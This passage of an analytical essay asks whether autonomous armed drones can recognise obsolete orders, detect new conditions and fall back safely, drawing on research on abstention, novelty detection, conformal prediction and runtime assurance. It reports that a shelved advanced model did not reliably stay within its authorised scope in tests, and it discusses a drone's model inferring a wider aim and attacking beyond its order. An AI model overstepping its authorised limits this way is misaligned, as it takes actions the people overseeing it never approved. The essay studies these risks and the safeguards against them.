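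Her point about reliability has held up better. A weapon has to be right nearly every time, and a model that solves a famous problem can still make a basic mistake on the next one. She also objects that generative models are harder to certify because they can give different outputs for the same input, and high scores on a few hard tasks don't address that objection.

Astra's results are also poor evidence about the much smaller model on a commander's drone. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. The same is true of praise. For the same reason, GPT-4's failures are poor evidence about Astra.

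### When there is no right answer

Once the column has crossed, the bridge order resembles a question with a false premise, namely where the bombs should land to stop the column from reaching this side. A skilled planner could answer it very well, but the correct response would be that the question no longer makes sense.

In 2025, language models were bad at declining to give a definite answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most.

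This is a reason to doubt that better reasoning will bring better judgement about when to stop. Training mainly on problems with solutions may do little to teach a model that some problems have none. The drones that were trained only on missions where the column was still on the far side had the same trouble.

The models tested in *AbstentionBench* may still have been able to tell which questions they couldn't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but fail to decline it. The researchers propose a method that makes the models abstain more often. If combat models behave in the same way, engineers might be able to use the internal signal to make a drone hold fire, but they would first have to show that the signal also appears when orders are obsolete.

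Both studies date from mid-2025, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can change in half a year, so their figures may not hold for current models. They are still a reason to run the same test on those models before trusting them with an order. Both studies also used written questions, and a model that answers a pointless question might still refuse to carry out a pointless attack.

### Infrared weapons and clouds

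The US Air Force has tried AI on a task closer to command. In DASH-2, a two-week trial near Las Vegas in summer 2025, software teams built tools to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Crews then did the job with and without the tools.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports results that Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described to reporters. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the people working alone produced three in 16 minutes. But the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Claude said one, for example, proposed an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

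The software had overlooked how two familiar things interact. An experienced officer knows that clouds can interfere with infrared weapons. An engineer could add a rule about this in a few minutes, and the general expects later versions to take such things into account. He also said that two weeks had left no time to build in checks. But the next bad option will probably involve a different pair of facts, and adding rules one at a time leads back to the endless lists of exceptions.

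The trial is weak evidence about general-purpose models. The reports don't establish that the tools were language models, and the general didn't say how many of the options were unusable or whether the crews' three were all sound. Even if only four of the ten had been usable, a crew with a minute to spare could have discarded the other six and still had more options than the crews' three. The general wants a human to do this checking "for the foreseeable future", but nobody can do it on a jammed drone.

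### Staying within the order

A drone that can infer the purpose of its order must also stay within the order's limits. If a language model infers that the column has crossed, it may also infer that attacking the column on the near bank would serve the commander's wider aim. The order never authorised that attack, and a model that gets better at inferring purpose won't necessarily get better at staying within limits.

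OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and claims that it is much better at understanding user intent. Weeks after Astra came out, however, the company dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the shelved model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

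This is a second-hand report about one unreleased model. Outsiders haven't seen the tests, so they can't tell how often or how seriously the model overstepped, and an office task is very different from a military strike. OpenAI also found the problem before release, which is the purpose of such tests. Still, this was one of the most advanced models, and its developer had strong commercial reasons to fix the fault, so a commander shouldn't assume that a capable model will keep to its limits.

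One precaution is to put the limits where the model can't change them. Ryan Tseng, the president of Shield AI, which makes military autonomy software, advises separating language models from an aircraft's flight controls and other critical systems, or keeping the AI "in a box", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On the bridge drones, ordinary code could enforce the twenty-minute and single-target limits. The language model could be allowed to stop an attack but not to start one or choose another target, so it would have no way to attack the column.

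The same arrangement limits what the model's common sense can achieve. The model could spare the refugees if the camera software described them correctly, and could call off the strike if the description included fresh tracks on the near bank. If the description included only an empty road, both the model and the lieutenant would have to guess whether the column had crossed or was running late.

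## Whether a machine can detect that conditions are new

To hold fire in an unfamiliar scene, a drone only needs to detect that the scene is unfamiliar, not understand it. Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. If these methods worked well enough, they would refute the critics' third premise, that the machine does not detect its own drop in performance.

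### A score and a threshold

Most of these methods give each input a score, treat inputs that score above a threshold as familiar, and flag the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways to get a score from a trained classifier, using either its outputs or the intermediate numbers it computes.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability,

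s(x) = max_k p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the classifier's confidence that the input x belongs to class k. This is the confidence figure behind the commander's 90% threshold. Li and colleagues report that it still does about as well as anything more elaborate on standard tests.

The energy score uses the raw class scores f_1(x) to f_K(x), before softmax turns them into percentages:

s(x) = log(e^f_1(x) + … + e^f_K(x)).

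Softmax gives the same 88% confidence to a vehicle with class scores of 3 and 1 and to a haystack with scores of 0.2 and −1.8. The energy method instead takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, which is 3.13 for the vehicle and 0.33 for the haystack, so a threshold of 2 would flag the haystack. (Strictly, the energy is minus this quantity, so familiar inputs should have low energy.) The method works only if strange inputs get low raw scores, and Hein and colleagues proved that inputs far from the training data can get very high ones.

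The Mahalanobis score measures distance instead:

s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c) Σ^−1 (z − μ_c)^T.

Here z is the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes just before the class scores. μ_c is the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula finds the nearest class and gives more weight to deviations that were rare in training. Suppose one feature usually varies by about 1 and another, independently, by about 10. If an input differs from the class average by 5 in both, the first feature adds 25 to the distance and the second adds only 0.25.

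Wherever engineers set a detector's threshold, they trade missing novel inputs against raising false alarms, so researchers use measures that account for this. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For the FPR@95, researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then calculate the share of novel inputs that also pass. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models this way and found that, with scores based on the classifier's outputs, an average of over 60% of novel images passed.

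### Five hundred and ninety alarms

Neither measure accounts for how often something new appears, but the value of an alarm depends on it. Suppose the drones' cameras take 10,000 frames, of which 1% show something novel, and the detector catches 95% of novel frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. It flags 95 of the 100 novel frames and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are real.

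That detector is much better than the ones in the benchmark. If it caught only 40 of the 100 novel frames, about 7% of its alarms would be correct. But if half of all frames were novel, 95% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. So the same software can be a nuisance over a quiet training area and very useful in an unfamiliar country, and a commander can't use the AUROC to predict which it will be.

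The effect of a false alarm depends on the drones' orders. It may delay firing by only half a second if they hold fire just while the alarm lasts, but it ends the mission if they turn for home. At two frames a second, twenty minutes over the bridge produces 2,400 frames. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one familiar frame in a thousand, with each error independent of the others, about 91% of missions would include at least one false alarm.

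Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the drones react. If the false alarm rate is 5% and errors are independent, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries. But a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame is likely to trigger another in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Strange things with ordinary features

Li and colleagues think a better threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because engineers need to know whether an input comes from outside the training data, and these methods measure something else. Low confidence shows only that the classifier can't easily choose between the classes it knows, and a large feature distance shows only that the classifier's internal numbers for that input are unusual.

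A network trained only to separate its classes may not learn the features that distinguish them from anything else. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A recogniser trained to separate armoured vehicles from cars might similarly fail to flag a farm tractor towing a family's furniture as unfamiliar.

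A detector can also mistake familiar conditions for new ones. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, and a classifier divides its confidence among those objects even though it trained on similar photographs. When Li and colleagues tested how well such photographs could be distinguished from novel ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. At the bridge, a tank parked beside a bus could set off an alarm although the recogniser had seen thousands of each.

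Larger models are better at detecting novel conditions, but the improvement with size is slow. To find the best that any detector could do with a given model's features, the researchers trained a separator on both familiar and novel pictures, whereas real detectors can't train on the novel ones. On the hardest test, the separator scored more than five points below perfect even with features from the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, and the real detectors did worse.

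One alternative is to add a class called "anything else" and fill it with examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. The network then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Another method trains the network to give low-confidence answers on a large collection of unusual pictures. This improved detection on most of the tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar things, a poor trade-off for an army that expects snow to change how familiar things look.

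Engineers want a recogniser whose answers stay the same in snow, but the better they succeed, the less anyone can tell from its outputs that it is snowing. No warning is needed if the recogniser still works, but it is dangerous for the outputs to stay the same when the answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues call the whole enterprise of detecting new conditions "fundamentally flawed". Their results support a warning against relying on such a detector, but one that misses 60% of novel scenes might still stop some bad strikes that nothing else would have stopped. Its main danger may be that a commander who knows the drones carry it gives them more freedom.

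### Foreign pictures that look more likely than familiar ones

Another approach uses a generative model, which needs no classes. It learns how likely any given picture is under the training data, so a foreign picture should come out as unlikely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it often doesn't. They trained a model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode each pixel value, with fewer bits meaning a more likely picture. Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits for new photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, so it rated the foreign pictures as more likely.

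A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothes, and two other types of generative model had the same problem. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals and vehicles as more likely than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the reversal partly to how much the pictures vary. If training values form a wide bell curve around zero, the curve is highest at zero, so new values that all lie close to zero will get a higher average likelihood than the training values. Pictures of house numbers vary less than pictures of animals and vehicles. Fog also makes a landscape plainer, so it might raise a drone's familiarity score when the score should fall.

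The researchers advised against relying on these likelihoods until people understood them better. The problem persisted beyond the models of 2018. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator could also fail badly, and they improved detection by making a generative model fit its training data less well.

### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that when familiar and novel inputs overlap, a program trained only on familiar data can't, in general, get ever closer to the best possible detector as the data grow. Inputs overlap when the same picture could come from either source. A photograph of a green lorry, for example, might show one of the army lorries in the training data or a farmer's. The best label depends on how many farmers are on the road, which the program can't learn from a training set that contains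 only army lorries.

Fang and colleagues also proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and new data do not overlap. It becomes learnable in narrower settings, for example when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A drone trained in open country may be in such a setting if it strays over a city. Refugee lorries on a road used by army lorries are much closer to the impossible case. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

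Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the negative theoretical results on OOD detection highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of these results become positive if the amount of training data needed is allowed to vary from case to case, rather than one amount having to be enough for every case. But a commander still needs to know whether her drones have had enough data for the place they are going, and she can't learn that from a guarantee of this sort.

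### A guarantee with a condition attached

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

Engineers collect calibration cases with known right answers and record 1 − p for each, where p is the program's confidence in the right answer. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they sort the numbers and take the 90th smallest as the limit. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, they take the number at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, the set includes every answer for which 1 minus the program's confidence in it is within the limit.

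The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case is the same sort as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the program's confidence is poorly calibrated.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions, and conformal prediction filters them. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks a person if more than one does. The method also keeps the set of remaining actions as small as it can on average, so that the robot doesn't ask more often than necessary.

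At the bridge, suppose that calibration has produced a limit of 0.7, so the set keeps every action with at least 30% confidence. If the planner gives 55% to destroying the bridge, 38% to waiting and 7% to returning, two actions remain and the drone should ask its commander. (With the link jammed, it needs a fallback instead.)

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and the critics say that in war they won't. In an unfamiliar scene, the planner could assign 97% confidence to destroying the bridge for a bad reason. Only that action would remain in the set, and the drone would carry it out without asking. The guarantee also holds only on average. If clear days make up 90% of the calibration cases and snowy days 10%, the sets could contain the right action 95% of the time on clear days and 45% of the time on snowy ones, and still reach 90% overall.

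Engineers can use the same ranking to set a novelty detector's threshold. The guarantee then limits false alarms on familiar inputs, but not how many novel inputs the detector misses.

### Monopoly with altered rules

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, funded ten teams to build agents that could cope with surprises and six teams to invent the surprises. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that a firewall separated the two groups because researchers who choose the surprises themselves can't fairly claim that their agents never expected them.

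In one of the tests, an agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three simpler programs. Partway through, the evaluators changed something, such as the rents or the board layout, for all the remaining games. The most successful agent stored expected values for the game, including the rent on each property and how often each number on the dice came up. When the game didn't match these values, the agent flagged a change and updated its estimate of what each move was worth.

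The evaluators counted a change as correctly detected only if the agent flagged it after it had happened and raised no false alarm before. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report these results for their agent, which won 76% of its games when nothing had changed:

| What changed | Difficulty | Correctly detected | Games won |
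|---|---|---|---|
| New types of object or action | Easy | 40% | 71% |
| New types of object or action | Hard | 48% | 29% |
| Values such as rents | Easy | 90% | 70% |
| Values such as rents | Hard | 75% | 62% |
| Positions and colour groups | Easy | 52% | 75% |
| Positions and colour groups | Hard | 32% | 82% |

Detecting a change was quite separate from coping with it. The agent missed about two thirds of the hard changes to the layout but won more often than usual. It detected nearly half of the hard new types but lost most of its games. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the programme as a whole, in which some agents coped because their approach never depended on the detail that had changed.

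This counts a little against the critics, since a machine that doesn't detect a change may still do well. But Monopoly is a forgiving test. The game gave the agent many of the current values directly, with no smoke or camouflage to hide them, and a player that loses one game because of a new rule can use what it learned in later games.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated combat scenario from the programme, in which an AI agent sends a fighter to destroy an ammunition store near enemy missile launchers. The agent succeeds when the missiles have their usual range. When the range increases, the agent doesn't register the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy. The paper also warns against raising alarms over trivial changes. A missile that flies 51 kilometres instead of the 50 in the agent's model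 is technically new, but an alarm about it would be a nuisance.

Their list of possible surprises includes decoys, broken sensors and civilian towns near the target, but nothing that would make the ammunition store no longer worth destroying. They keep the agent's own goal fixed because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. That is reasonable for studying how agents adapt, but the scenario therefore leaves out the case in which the column has already crossed.

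### Comparing what happens with what should have happened

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, adapted an agent called HYDRA to a similar mission. HYDRA has an explicit model of how its world works and uses it to predict the result of a plan. After each simulated battle, it compares the predicted and actual results on a few chosen variables. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the values in its model until the predictions fit again, then plans with the corrected model. The standard planners that came with the simulators failed completely when conditions changed.

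The method resembles the way Klein's experts notice trouble. It can detect a change that doesn't look strange, because it compares results with a prediction instead of comparing new pictures with the training pictures. But people have to build the model and choose the variables, and the method misses any change that affects none of those variables. HYDRA also makes its comparison only after the battle. An air force might accept losing one uncrewed aircraft to learn a missile's new range, but the drones at the bridge have to detect the change before they strike.

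DARPA's other programme, on competency-aware machine learning, had a more modest aim and is now complete. When it began, DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems couldn't alert their human partners when changing weather or light affected their competence. The programme set out to give learning systems knowledge of the conditions in which they had learned and the situations their methods suited. According to DARPA's *CAML*, a commander could use this knowledge before a mission to decide how much autonomy to grant.

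Some new conditions can be detected simply by comparing them with a record of the training conditions. If the recogniser's training photographs all date from summer and the forecast is for snow, the commander can keep the drones on the ground. The drones could make a similar check in flight with a thermometer and a light meter. Such records cover only the conditions that somebody thought to write down, but season, light and height probably account for a good share of the failures in new conditions.

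### Ships as anomalies

Recent work on radar often uses out-of-distribution detection to find targets rather than to recognize new conditions. *GEPC* (2026) does this with synthetic aperture radar images, treating patches of empty sea as familiar and any patch that contains a ship as novel. The underlying model needs no extra training on radar images. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its method detects radar targets effectively under various noise conditions.

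A detector like this could find a type of ship that nobody had photographed before, which is an advantage over a recogniser with a fixed list of classes. The sea also helps because it is a fairly uniform background. But an alarm shows only that something is there, and a fishing boat might trigger it as readily as a destroyer. It doesn't show whether the drone's recogniser is working properly.

In one test in *GEPC*, the pictures of empty sea come from one collection and the pictures of ships from another. A high score there might partly reflect differences between the collections, much as the pneumonia detector learned to recognise the hospital, so the test that takes both from the same collection is the better guide.

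### An ordinary picture of a pointless target

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) defines novelty using a measure of dissimilarity that depends on the task. Two plainly different things can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference doesn't matter for the task. For example, whether there are tanks on the far road is irrelevant to finding the bridge but crucial to stopping the column. Fresh snow on the bridge hardly matters for stopping the column.

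Scores based on softmax, energy and feature distance reflect what the network learned in order to label pictures, so they don't measure dissimilarity in this way. A stricter threshold would flag more pictures with snow and fog, but it would not flag more orders that are obsolete.

Planners could instead adapt HYDRA's method and write down what the drones should see if the plan is still sound. If intelligence analysts expect the column at a crossroads beyond the bridge by six o'clock, an empty crossroads at ten past six is a surprise, even if the scene looks ordinary. An order to attack only when tanks are in sight is a simple version of the same idea.

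The drones would then detect that something was wrong, but not what. Suppose the planners think there is a 70% chance that the column is on time, a 20% chance that it is late and a 10% chance that it has already crossed. Suppose also that the drones would miss a punctual column one time in ten, perhaps because it had stopped under the trees. The road would look empty on 37% of missions. On those missions, the column would be late 54% of the time, across the river 27% of the time, and present but unseen 19% of the time.

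So the bridge would have lost its purpose in only about a quarter of the cases that raised the alarm. A pass over the near bank to look for fresh tracks might show whether it had, but would use some of the drones' twenty minutes. Holder and colleagues point out that agents that can act can look for information in this way, while a program that only labels pictures has to wait for someone to correct it.

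## Whether a machine has a safe fallback in combat

An alarm about the empty road helps only if the drones have something safe to do next. A lift that detects a fault can stop at the nearest floor, but every fallback for a drone carrying a bomb over enemy territory has a drawback. Aviation engineers have worked on fallbacks for decades, and their method works very well for certain dangers.

### A simple controller behind a complicated one

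The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

On a drone, the advanced controller might be a neural network that flies well but is too complicated for anyone to check fully. The simple controller can do very little, perhaps only level the wings and climb, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. Many times a second, a monitor predicts where the advanced controller's next command would leave the drone. The command goes through if the simple controller could still rescue the drone from there. Otherwise, a switch hands control to the simple controller at once.

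Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe, and engineers can change it without checking everything again. Building several different versions of a program can either increase or reduce a system's reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, having a simple and reliable core matters most.

The difficult part is working out when the backup can still rescue the vehicle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

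Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, but this is often too hard for a complex aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight and check that it ends in a state the vehicle can stay in, such as parked for a car or circling for an aeroplane. The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

### Forty-four metres

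Suppose a ground vehicle is driving towards an obstacle at speed v. Its backup controller takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a. To stop in time, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 4 + 40 = 44 metres, so the monitor must hand over while the obstacle is at least that far away. At 40 m/s, the minimum distance is 168 metres.

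The monitor can follow its rule correctly and the vehicle can still crash if the assumed braking rate or the measured distance is wrong. If ice reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that hands over at 44 metres hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensor reads 44 metres when the true distance is 34, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Engineers can add a safety margin, but a monitor that brakes for everything within 100 metres would make the vehicle useless in a town.

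### Pulling up

The US Air Force has had a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

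*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one later rescue. Both organisations have an interest in a high number, but it is easier to check whether an aircraft was about to hit the ground than to check most other claims about safety software.

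The potential benefit of automatic ground collision avoidance is large, because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps now plan to fit a similar system to their F/A-18s and admit that it could have prevented several fatal crashes.

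The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to make the system wait until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

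In these rescues, Auto GCAS corrected the pilot's mistake, which counts against any general claim that machines can't be trusted in an emergency. But it doesn't need to understand the mission to do this.

### Unproven programs in an F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used protections of this sort to let AI agents fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In September 2023, the agents flew it in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

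Gray, a safety pilot, told The Air Current that the team had handed the aircraft to "completely unproven robots", but he said every test was officially low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. He gave much of the credit to the aircraft's "safety trips", which limited what the agents could do. Engineers could rewrite the flight software overnight and fly it the next morning, and they changed more than 100,000 lines.

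According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots aboard could also switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. Drones behind enemy lines have no safety pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other things the X-62A's tests lacked, including real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the Air Force still expects the tests to inform the design of its planned fleet of more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft.

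*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a newer safety filter that researchers fitted to the X-62A a year after the dogfights. As the aircraft nears a limit, the filter mixes in more and more of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, rather than switching to it abruptly. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits on height, area and g-force.

The filter passed all 14 tests, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the researchers' model had simplified how the controls respond. This was the same sort of error as the car's on ice, though it was harmless here. The researchers stress that the guarantee depends on the model.

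A filter can also interfere with a trained controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable, as it would be under jamming. Both use the same worst-case estimate of the situation. Using it to override the drones' commands made no measurable difference, but giving it to the drones as input cut near-collisions by 90%. The drones had learned to avoid collisions with manoeuvres that take several steps, and the overrides interrupted them. At the bridge, a method like the second might treat any part of the span hidden by smoke as if people were on it.

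ASTM F3269 is a standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that it allows several backup controllers on one aircraft, such as one to avoid the ground and another to stay out of a no-fly zone. These controllers can conflict. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might enter the no-fly zone to avoid a hill.

### What the guarantee needs

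Runtime assurance needs a limit that someone can write down, sensors that can measure how close the drone is to it, and a safe state to enter. The dangers at the bridge meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Danger | Limit | What the drones must measure | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | A minimum height | Position and terrain | Level flight higher up |
| Leaving the permitted area | A line on a map | Position | Circling inside the area |
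| Killing refugees | No people near the bridge | Who is on it or approaching it | Holding fire, if the bomb is still aboard |
| Destroying a bridge the commander now needs | Nobody can state it fully | The column's location and the commander's current plans | Holding fire, unless the column is about to cross |

Mistaken target choice fails mostly on the first two conditions. The limit for refugees is easy to state, but the monitor has to recognise people to enforce it. A monitor that uses the same recogniser as the drone will make the same mistakes.

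Even a perfect recogniser would need to predict who will be near the target when the bomb lands. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb takes about ten seconds to fall 500 metres. In that time, people walking at 1.5 m/s cover 15 metres and a bus at 15 m/s covers 150, so a bridge that is empty when the drone releases the bomb may be full when the bomb lands. The drone would have to hold fire whenever a bus was within 150 metres and heading for the bridge, because the simple controller usually cannot redirect or stop a bomb once it is falling.

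Simplex works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can check that a list of numbers is in order without knowing how a program sorted it. There is no similarly easy way to check that a strike still serves the commander's intent. A monitor that could do this would need most of the judgement that the advanced controller lacks, and would then be too complex to verify.

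Some researchers have started to monitor the mission as well as the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work as focused mainly on matters such as collisions. Its framework checks whether a command still allows a car to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could stop the drones from using up the battery they need to get home, but it would not detect when a feasible mission no longer served its purpose.

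### Four fallbacks over the bridge

Holding fire is the obvious first step, and roughly what Directive 3000.09 calls for when a weapon can't keep to its limits. It spares the refugees and keeps the bridge available to friendly troops, but it also lets the tanks cross. It is also an incomplete fallback for a weapon that is still flying, because a drone that is itself the bomb must come down somewhere.

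Loitering leaves the decision open, which is valuable when the column may only be late, but it uses battery power and gives the enemy longer to shoot the drones down. It also needs a rule for when the hold ends. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the danger has passed from systems that wait for a separate release, sometimes from a person. A drone that needs a person's release cannot attack while its radio is jammed, but one that resumes by itself might bomb the bridge during a two-second gap in the smoke.

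Returning to base saves the drones for another mission, but it abandons this one, and the enemy might follow them to the launch site. The drones also have to get past their own side's air defences, and in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet that was returning to base.

The decision to turn back has the same form as the braking rule. A drone 24 kilometres from home that flies at 20 m/s needs 20 minutes to get there, so it must turn back while it has at least 20 minutes of battery left. Against a headwind of 10 m/s, it needs 40 minutes. If nobody allowed for the wind and the drone turns back with only 20 minutes left, it will come down about halfway home, possibly in a village, while still armed.

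Self-destruction keeps the software away from an enemy, who could search a working copy for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. But self-destruction always means losing the drone, the wreckage can kill people below, and nobody can undo it after a false alarm.

For the bridge order, the drone could sensibly hold fire and circle, turn for home while it still has enough battery, and self-destruct over open ground only if it can't get back. A commander whose troops on the near bank have no other protection might accept more risk from the strike, but she would have to decide this before launch.

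A lieutenant at the bridge has no safe option either, since she can't make the column wait. But she can improvise, while the drones have only the fallbacks that somebody gave them. She might send two soldiers onto the bridge to hurry the refugees across and then destroy it behind them.

### Making the drones give up

An enemy who knows what triggers a fallback can trigger it on purpose. If the drones go home when they lose their link, he can jam it. If they hold fire when they see people on the bridge, he can stand mannequins there. As an invented example, suppose the drones would stop the column on nine missions in ten when the fallback isn't triggered, but the enemy can trigger it on eight in ten. They would then stop the column on fewer than two missions in ten.

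Auto GCAS has less of this problem, partly because its requirements forbid an automatic pull-up if a system it depends on has failed. A pull-up based on bad data could itself cause a crash, so the aircraft goes without the protection instead. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and the terrain map, according to AFRL, so an enemy who jams GPS might be able to take the protection away, but the pilot can still fly.

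When a sensor fails on an armed drone, the safer default is to hold fire. But then anyone who can make the sensor fail can also stop the attack. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance adds parts that can break and gives hackers more to attack.

The drones would be harder to trick into holding fire if they took a second look from another angle, or with an infrared camera that would show the mannequins were cold. If the enemy forces real civilians onto the bridge, holding fire may still be right even though the enemy arranged the situation, and a lieutenant would face the same blackmail.

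The greater risk may be that commanders remove a safeguard after a few wasted missions. Fighter pilots might have switched off Auto GCAS after a single false alarm. A commander whose bridge missions keep failing because of mannequins will be tempted to remove the rule about people.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that is safe for one machine can cause trouble when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog (Hoodline, 2025).

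Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says that cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The figure of 1,500 seems too high, since Fortune says Waymo ran hundreds of cars in the city, and it may count some cars more than once, but this doesn't affect the authority's account of the blocked emergency vehicles.

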